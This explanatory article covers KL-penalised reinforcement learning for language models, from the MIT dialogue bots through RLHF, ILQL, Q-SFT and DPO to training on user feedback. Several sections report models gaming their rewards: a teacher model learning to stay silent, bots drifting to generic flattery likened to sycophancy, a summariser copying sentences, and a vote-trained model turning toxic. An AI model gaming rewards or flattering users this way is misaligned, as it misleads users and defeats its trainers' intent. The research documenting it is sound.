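Tests of two open reward models, which score text according to human preferences, found that their score distributions were mostly light-tailed. A separate search looked for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out worse cases.

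This kind of failure is unlikely to explain the dialogue bots' degenerate outputs. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, and the question and sentiment rewards both have a fixed maximum. Counts of laughter or of words in the user's answer have none, but a bot can't make a user type a thousand words.

Their independence assumption is more relevant. They think real reward errors probably violate it, in which case even light-tailed errors can lead to bad outcomes. In the dialogue work, the error probably depended on the kind of language used. Cheerful phrases scored well on sentiment regardless of what the user had asked, so selecting for reward also selected for replies that ignored the question.

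### Priors that imitate people

A language model only approximates how people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weakens the penalty, because a policy can be close to the model but far from the people the model imitates. Suppose people never insult a user who says hello, but the model gives an insult a probability of 0.1%. The people's KL divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats, and a policy identical to the model has a divergence of zero from it. But the policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because it gives some probability to a reply that people never write.

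The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that applies Bayes' rule to every computable hypothesis about the people it has observed and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. In a situation unlike any it has seen, the imitator assigns some probability to people starting to follow a simple new rule. If describing the rule takes 20 extra bits, that hypothesis has a weight of at least one in 2²⁰ relative to the original. A policy can therefore follow the rule for any length of time with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. More training data helps only very slowly.

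The result assumes an imitator that no one can build, and it matters only if policies with nearly maximal reward are harmful. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in a real model. They used Mixtral, an open language model, both to write a student's replies and as the prior for a teacher. The teacher's reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher's total divergence from the prior could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

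The teacher was rewarded for the student's sentiment, much as the MIT group rewarded user sentiment, but it learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was too, and the sentiment program scored the student's silence as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many of them fit into an episode. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After a few empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the untrained model to the teacher with 10 nats of divergence in 85% of comparisons, and to the one with 20 nats in 89%.

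A KL divergence of ten nats lets a policy always do something that the model does about once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from the model. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is a simple rule for reasons unrelated to its reward.

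The MIT bots couldn't have learned this behavior from the filtered data, because pairs with one-character responses had been discarded. But the KL penalty on a stock phrase may have shrunk in the same way. If the prior assigned "i'm so excited" a higher probability after it had appeared once, the penalty for the second use would have been smaller than for the first. VHRED's context covers five utterances, which is enough for such an effect, but the group published no divergence figures for successive replies.

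Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the prior. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently credible hypothesis assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. Under the theorem's assumptions, and with high probability, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the real demonstrator. Nobody has a practical version yet, and the method needs people available to answer its requests. It also wouldn't remove the cheerful replies, because it excludes what people never do, and people often wish each other a great day.

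### Cheerfulness and flattery

The drift toward compliments resembles sycophancy, the tendency of a system trained on human approval to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. The MIT group's list of supportive phrases includes "you're right" and "that's a good idea", which please most people with little risk. Both are also common in human conversation, so a KL penalty barely discourages them.

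The bots were cheerful partly because the 2020 formula rewarded their own positive tone. The 2019 formula is better evidence for the comparison because it didn't reward the bots' tone, and they still became more cheerful and supportive. They must have learned this from the other signals, most plausibly from users' responses to friendly replies.

The analogy to sycophancy fails in two respects. A system has to infer what a particular user believes before it can agree sycophantically, whereas the bots' warmth was generic. Also, telling someone who has only said hello that they are "not alone" doesn't endorse any opinion.

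The other difference is that users didn't approve. In 2020, the KL-control bots had vote scores of 0.09 and 0.04, compared with 0.27 for the prior, although people laughed more and wrote more positively when talking to them. The bot that learned from its own sentiment had the lowest diversity of the eight single-reward bots (1.88) and the lowest total rating. The problem therefore showed up in human ratings, but ratings would be much less useful for detecting flattery that users enjoy, because those users would rate the bot highly.

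## What later language-model training kept and dropped

The MIT method combined a KL penalty toward a frozen language model, Q-learning over single tokens, and rewards inferred from users' reactions. Three months after the first dialogue preprint, researchers at OpenAI had adopted the penalty and replaced the other two components. The penalty then became a standard part of language-model training. A smaller group kept developing token-level value learning. Users' reactions returned as a training signal once large chat logs were available.

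### The penalty with a learned reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue stories and summarise texts. They write that they follow Jaques and colleagues' papers of 2017 and 2019 in using a KL constraint to keep the model from drifting too far. The reward for an output y to an input x is

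R(x, y) = r(x, y) − c · log( π(y|x) / p(y|x) )

Dividing by c gives the KL-control objective. Most later papers write β for c and call the prior the reference model.

The task reward r came from people's direct judgements. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The researchers scaled its scores to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, which makes c easier to interpret. For news summaries they set c to 0.1, so one standard deviation of reward offset 10 nats of divergence. In the earlier chatbot example, a reward of 0.46 at c = 2 offset 0.23 nats. In some runs they instead chose a target divergence, and the program adjusted c by up to 2% at a time to reach it.

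Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages variety, and it keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate. It also defines part of the story-writing task, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The learning algorithm was PPO, a policy-gradient method. The policy generates new text, the reward model scores it, and the update changes the probabilities of the tokens just generated. No step takes a maximum over thousands of untested tokens. But the reward model can still inaccurately score text unlike the examples people labelled, so extrapolation error now occurs in the reward instead of the Q-values.

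The researchers measured this effect by comparing two ways of collecting labels. In the "offline" version, people judged only the original model's outputs, although the policy still generated new text during training. In the "online" version, people also judged the policy's outputs as it trained. The two versions did equally well on stories. On summaries, labellers preferred the online version in 64% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles.

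People preferred stories from the model trained on 5,000 labels to the untouched model's 88% of the time when the goal was a positive tone and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. The MIT bots had done worse than their prior, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the better result to one cause. GPT-2 was about ten times the size of VHRED and generated a single passage instead of one side of a conversation. The judges in the GPT-2 study also rated the same quality that the reward model had learned to predict.

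The KL penalty didn't correct a flawed reward. After training on 60,000 labels, the summariser copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to its summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. They also note that before this training the model already copied some of the time and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced the copying.

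### Where current training keeps the penalty

This combination of a learned reward, newly written text and a KL penalty became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The prior is often a model already fine-tuned on example answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the penalty as typical of RLHF, because a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit errors in that reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a similar reason and adds that, without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses.

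Specialised models use the KL penalty too. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, keeps it to prevent "language degradation" and drift from the required answer format. It averages the penalty over the length of the answer, whereas KL-control sums it. A long answer can therefore depart much further from the prior in total for the same penalty.

The main exception is training on reasoning problems, where some researchers drop the KL penalty. The model writes out a long chain of steps, and its reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. These researchers argue that a model naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns to reason this way, so the penalty holds back useful changes. A reward based on checking the answer is also harder to exploit than a learned reward, although a model can still reach a correct answer by bad reasoning.

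*APO* (2025) compares training with and without the KL penalty on models that reason about images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on reasoning for most of training, but its scores later began to fall while the penalised model kept improving. The penalised model also did better on general benchmarks throughout. The paper attributes the decline to forgetting, as the unpenalised model moved further from the prior. On this evidence, removing the penalty suits a short run with a single goal better than a long run after which the model must still be generally useful.

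*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty in long training runs on reasoning, for stability and variety, but reports that the penalty can grow to dominate the loss, so that the policy hardly changes. The paper therefore periodically replaces the prior with a recent copy of the policy. As in Rawlik and colleagues' version of Ψ-learning, the penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each stage of training, but not its total distance from the original model.

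Three resets at c = 2 divide training into four stages. If training finds the best policy at every stage, the result should be the same as keeping the original prior and reducing c to 0.5. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this by keeping the prior fixed and dividing c by the current stage number. This worked better than a constant c but not as well as resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy close to where the previous stage found good answers, while a weaker penalty toward the original model does not.

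*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the KL penalty only to tokens whose advantage is exactly zero. A token's advantage is how much better or worse it did than expected, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the prior only where the reward provides no signal. The recipe also trains the model to imitate its original answers to about 2,500 general prompts per round. This imitation works in the direction of the forward KL divergence, so it discourages the loss of variety that the MIT penalty barely affected.

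### Choosing among whole replies

Researchers who continued with offline Q-learning changed other parts of the method. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a bargaining chatbot that scores complete replies instead of individual tokens. GPT-2, fine-tuned on conversations between buyers and sellers, writes five candidate replies, which the bot combines with five possible prices. A Q-network scores the 25 combinations, and the bot samples one from a softmax over the scores.

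Like DBCQ, CHAI uses a language model to generate candidates and a Q-network to select among them. But CHAI selects a whole reply instead of each token, so bad Q-values can only lead to the wrong reply, while in DBCQ they can make a sentence incoherent partway through. CHAI also applies the reward for the user's reaction to the whole reply, so it doesn't have to pass that reward back through ten or twenty tokens.

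The reward was the sale price as a share of the list price, multiplied by 10, with a penalty of 20 if the negotiation failed. Each bot negotiated 200 times with each of five simulated buyers. The best version of CHAI closed 88.7% of deals and earned 0.67 of the list price on average, counting failed deals as zero. The fine-tuned language model alone closed 32.9% and earned 0.21.

Sixteen people then negotiated twice with each of three bots and rated them on four five-point scales. CHAI's simplest version scored 15.84 out of 20, compared with 12.84 for the language model. Their fluency scores were similar (4.31 and 4.06), as expected if the same model writes the sentences. Offline reinforcement learning had therefore improved human ratings over the underlying language model, which it had not done for the MIT bots. But CHAI's task was much narrower, and the sale price measured success directly.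 Verma and colleagues cite the MIT work but did not test their bot against it.

They also tried three ways of limiting overestimation and found little difference in average revenue. One was a KL penalty applied only to the prices. The evidence is therefore stronger for letting a language model write the candidates than for any particular penalty.

### Learning values from recorded tokens only

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) returned to treating single tokens as actions in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. In its updates, their method, ILQL, estimates the value of the next state with a separate output, V(s), trained using only the Q-values of recorded tokens. Ψ-learning instead sums the exponentials of all the tokens' values, including thousands with no recorded outcome.

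V(s) has to estimate the value of a good choice in that state rather than an average one. ILQL therefore uses an unequal loss, which can penalise underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. If two recorded tokens are equally common and have Q-values of 0 and 1, an ordinary squared loss puts V at 0.5, while this unequal loss puts it at 0.9. Penalising underestimates more heavily moves V closer to the maximum. Since most conversation states have only one recorded token, the network has to learn from similar states what a better choice is worth.

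ILQL adds a loss term that lowers the Q-values of tokens missing from the data. To generate text, it multiplies each token's probability under a language model fine-tuned on the recorded text by exp((Q − V)/c). G-learning's policy has the same form, but ILQL's value estimates don't include a penalty for diverging from the language model, so the language model affects generation but not planning.

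### A direct test of Ψ-learning

Snell and colleagues also ran the closest test of the 2019 method by an outside group. In their task, one program asks questions about a hidden picture and another answers. The questioner loses 1 point for every turn in which a third program can't identify the picture from the conversation, and 2 points whenever the answer is "yes" or "no". The recorded conversations contain many yes-or-no questions, so a method has to depart from the data to score well. Snell and colleagues used a small version of GPT-2 for every method and scored each method on 1,024 conversations.

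| Method | How it learns | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | Values from recorded tokens, weighted toward the better ones | −5.57 |
| Single-step RL | The same, without the extra weight on better tokens | −5.91 |
| Decision transformer | Imitates the data given a desired total reward | −6.70 |
| Token-level CQL | Q-learning that lowers the values of unrecorded tokens | −7.32 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Imitates only the best recorded conversations | −7.48 |
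| Ψ-learning | KL-control with a soft backup | −10.05 |
| Fine-tuning | Imitates all the data | −10.85 |

Ψ-learning used the fine-tuned model in the last row as its prior and improved on it by 0.80 points, compared with 5.28 for ILQL. Snell and colleagues found Ψ-learning "highly unstable to train" and saw it produce incomprehensible text, even after reducing the learning rate tenfold. They tried three values of c and acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped.

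Snell and colleagues' version differed from the MIT system in ways that could have hurt it. It used a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.5, which lets errors propagate much further. It also had new output layers, whereas the MIT system started from the language model's own outputs, which gave implausible words low values even if they never appeared in the data. If a new layer gives all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens a value near zero, the log-sum-exp adds about 10.8 nats to the value of every state before any learning. Snell and colleagues don't test whether this caused the instability.

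The result is good evidence that Ψ-learning doesn't carry over easily to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It is weaker evidence about how the 2019 bots would compare with ILQL on the bots' own data, because the task had a clear score and people didn't rate the conversations.

CHAI matched ILQL's score of −5.57 on this task but took 12.1 seconds per conversation, compared with ILQL's 5.1, because it wrote several complete replies at each turn. Its results also depended more on its settings than ILQL's did.

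### Keeping the pretrained outputs

Another disadvantage of new output layers is that they discard the probabilities the language model has already learned. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) therefore trains the probabilities themselves to represent Q-values. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each recorded token. Q-SFT instead weights each recorded token by its estimated value, which must lie between 0 and 1, and divides the remaining weight equally among all other tokens.

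Suppose earlier speakers chose a token half the time in some state, and its value is 0.6. Its probability in the trained network settles near 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by the recorded frequency recovers the value of 0.6, which the next update can use. The target for a recorded token is

r + γ · max over a′ of ( p_Q(a′|s′) / p_D(a′|s′) )

Here p_Q is the trained probability and p_D is the token's probability in the data, which another copy of the language model estimates.

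The maximum still covers the whole vocabulary, and dividing by a very small frequency could magnify an error. Hong and colleagues prove that with exact training, the learned probabilities don't exceed the correct Q-values, except possibly for tokens with almost no value. They describe Q-SFT as the first value-based method, to their knowledge, that fine-tunes a model without changing its architecture. Ψ-learning had already reused a pretrained network's output layer in 2017, but with small recurrent networks and a squared or similar loss.

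The comparison used 100 trials per task, mostly with a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. In Twenty Questions, where the player loses a point for each wrong guess or question, Q-SFT scored −13.1, ILQL −14.2 and plain fine-tuning −17.3. In an online shopping task, Q-SFT scored 0.63 and plain fine-tuning 0.55. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, ILQL scored slightly higher than Q-SFT (−2.08 against −2.11). The comparison did not include Ψ-learning. ILQL did worse than plain fine-tuning on chess and on most of the household tasks in the same study, which helps explain why token-level value learning remained unusual.

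Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, stay closer to the MIT method. Their intermediate equations match G-learning and Ψ-learning, but they reject both as practical training targets. G-learning requires running the prior alongside the trained model whenever it generates text. Ψ-learning has a poor starting point because a language model's logits, its raw outputs before the softmax, can differ from log-probabilities by an offset that can vary by state.

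ShiQ removes this problem by learning only the change from the prior. If ℓ stands for the trained model's logits, ℓ₀ for the prior's, and v and v₀ for their log-sum-exps, the equation is

ℓ(s, a) − ℓ₀(s, a) = r(s, a)/c + γ · ( v(s′) − v₀(s′) )

At the start of training, ℓ equals ℓ₀, so if the reward is 0, both sides are 0 and nothing changes. The best policy is the same as in Ψ-learning.

Clavier and colleagues also combine the equation over several tokens, because a one-step update carries a reward back only one token. They tested the method on preference data and on conversations in which the model uses software tools, and describe it as effective in both.

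*Q♯* (2025) estimates the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just the average. This suits KL-control because the value of a state within a reply is c times the logarithm of the prior's average of exp(r/c). If 10% of the prior's continuations earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, that value is 0.25 at c = 0.5, while the average reward is 0.1. The paper reports higher accuracy on mathematical problems than earlier value-based methods, with less divergence from the prior. This comparison supports this family of objectives, but solving mathematical problems is very different from open-ended chat.

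### Language-model logits as Q-values

Another line of work arrived at the Ψ-function without Q-learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measuring both against a frozen prior. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked what such a model has learned about single tokens.

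Rafailov and colleagues start from the same token-level objective as KL-control, without discounting. Their equation for the soft Q-function, Q, is the Bellman equation for Ψ multiplied by c, so Ψ = Q/c and the best policy is π ∝ exp(Ψ). A language model also chooses tokens by a softmax over its logits, so any language model is the best policy for some reward, and its logits multiplied by c are the corresponding soft Q-values. They prove that, under mild assumptions, each reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function and vice versa.

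The earlier three-word example shows how to recover the reward. The prior gives "okay", "great" and "haha" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the trained policy at c = 0.5 gives them about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. For each word, c · log(π/p) comes to −1.06, −0.06 and 0.94. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each minus the state's value of 1.06. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't affect which word is better.

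Jaques and colleagues trained a network to make its outputs satisfy the Bellman equation for a reward they had chosen. Rafailov and colleagues show that a language model's outputs always satisfy it for some reward, and DPO adjusts the model until that reward agrees with people's preferences. The implied reward may be erratic, so an arbitrary language model doesn't necessarily contain useful value estimates. The result also doesn't support the 2019 learning rule, because DPO never updates one estimate from another.

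One experiment tested whether a DPO model can assign credit to individual tokens. The researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The implied reward was low at the incorrect details and changed little elsewhere, although the model had learned only from preferences between whole summaries. By contrast, the MIT method's discounting assigns credit mainly by distance from the end of the reply. The evidence for the DPO result is a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

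They also tested beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts and extends them in parallel. If the logits are Q-values, this amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five candidates raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 posts. With more candidates, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. The wider search eventually selected texts whose value was overestimated, as Q-learning does with actions.

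### Learning from users' next messages

The MIT group had found votes too rare to train on. Snell and colleagues had enough, with 4 million Reddit comments and their recorded votes, but votes still weren't a good measure of what to write. The researchers trained ILQL with a reward of 10 for a comment with a positive vote count and 0 for one with a negative count. A separate classifier that predicted votes gave the trained system's comments an average of 9.83, compared with 4.87 for plain fine-tuning. But on a toxicity test where harmless comments score 0, the same system averaged −5.00, the score for a moderately toxic comment.

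Chat logs contain a richer signal, because people who dislike an assistant's answer often explain what they wanted instead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such messages in two large public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. They tested whether a model benefits from the content of the feedback, such as a request for clarification, as well as from whether it was positive or negative. Using the content improved performance on a benchmark of short, researcher-written questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that user feedback is informative about users but noisy as training data.

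Much of the noise comes from messages that aren't feedback, since a user may just be moving on to the next part of a task. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains directly on users' follow-up messages and tests the effect of messages unrelated to the model's answer. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the advantages for these messages were close to zero, so they would hardly change the model. This helps guard against irrelevant messages, but a relevant message can still be mistaken or ask for something harmful.

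*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) filters the messages before training. A language model reads the conversation and extracts specific instructions for improving the first answer. It is told to ignore small talk and new questions, and to return nothing if the user only expresses satisfaction. In the exam example, the filter would discard "haha, sleep", the kind of response that earned the MIT bot most of its reward. This removes a direct incentive to make users laugh or flatter them, but also ignores evidence that an answer was good.

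*UPSHIFT* (2026) states the assumption behind this kind of learning as an inequality in which the answer after a user's feedback is worth more to that user, on average, than the answer before it. The paper lists three ways this can fail for a single message: the model misunderstands the feedback, the message continues the task instead of correcting the answer, or the user's goals change. Its method uses a person's past conversations to steer the model's answers to that person without changing the model's weights, so misreading one user's messages can't alter the model that everyone else uses.
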